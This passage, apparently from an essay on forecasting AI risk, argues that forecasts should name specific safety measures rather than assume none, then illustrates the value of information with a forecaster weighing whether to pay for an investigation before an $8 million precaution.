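The assumption about how people will respond to the risk needs the most care. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate scientists can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions, but it is hard to describe AI development without safety work. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so "no safety measures" is a vague assumption for a forecast. It is better to name specific measures, such as tests by outside experts before release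 or limits on which systems an agent may enter.

Ben's last entry also shows how firm his 5% is. Another forecaster might give the same event 5% and expect no available evidence to change it. Both would make the same choice if they had to decide today, but only Ben has a reason to wait. If an investigation could establish whether a report like Ana's exists, Ben should pay $500,000 for it before deciding on the $8 million precaution. If the investigation costs $3 million, he should decide without it.
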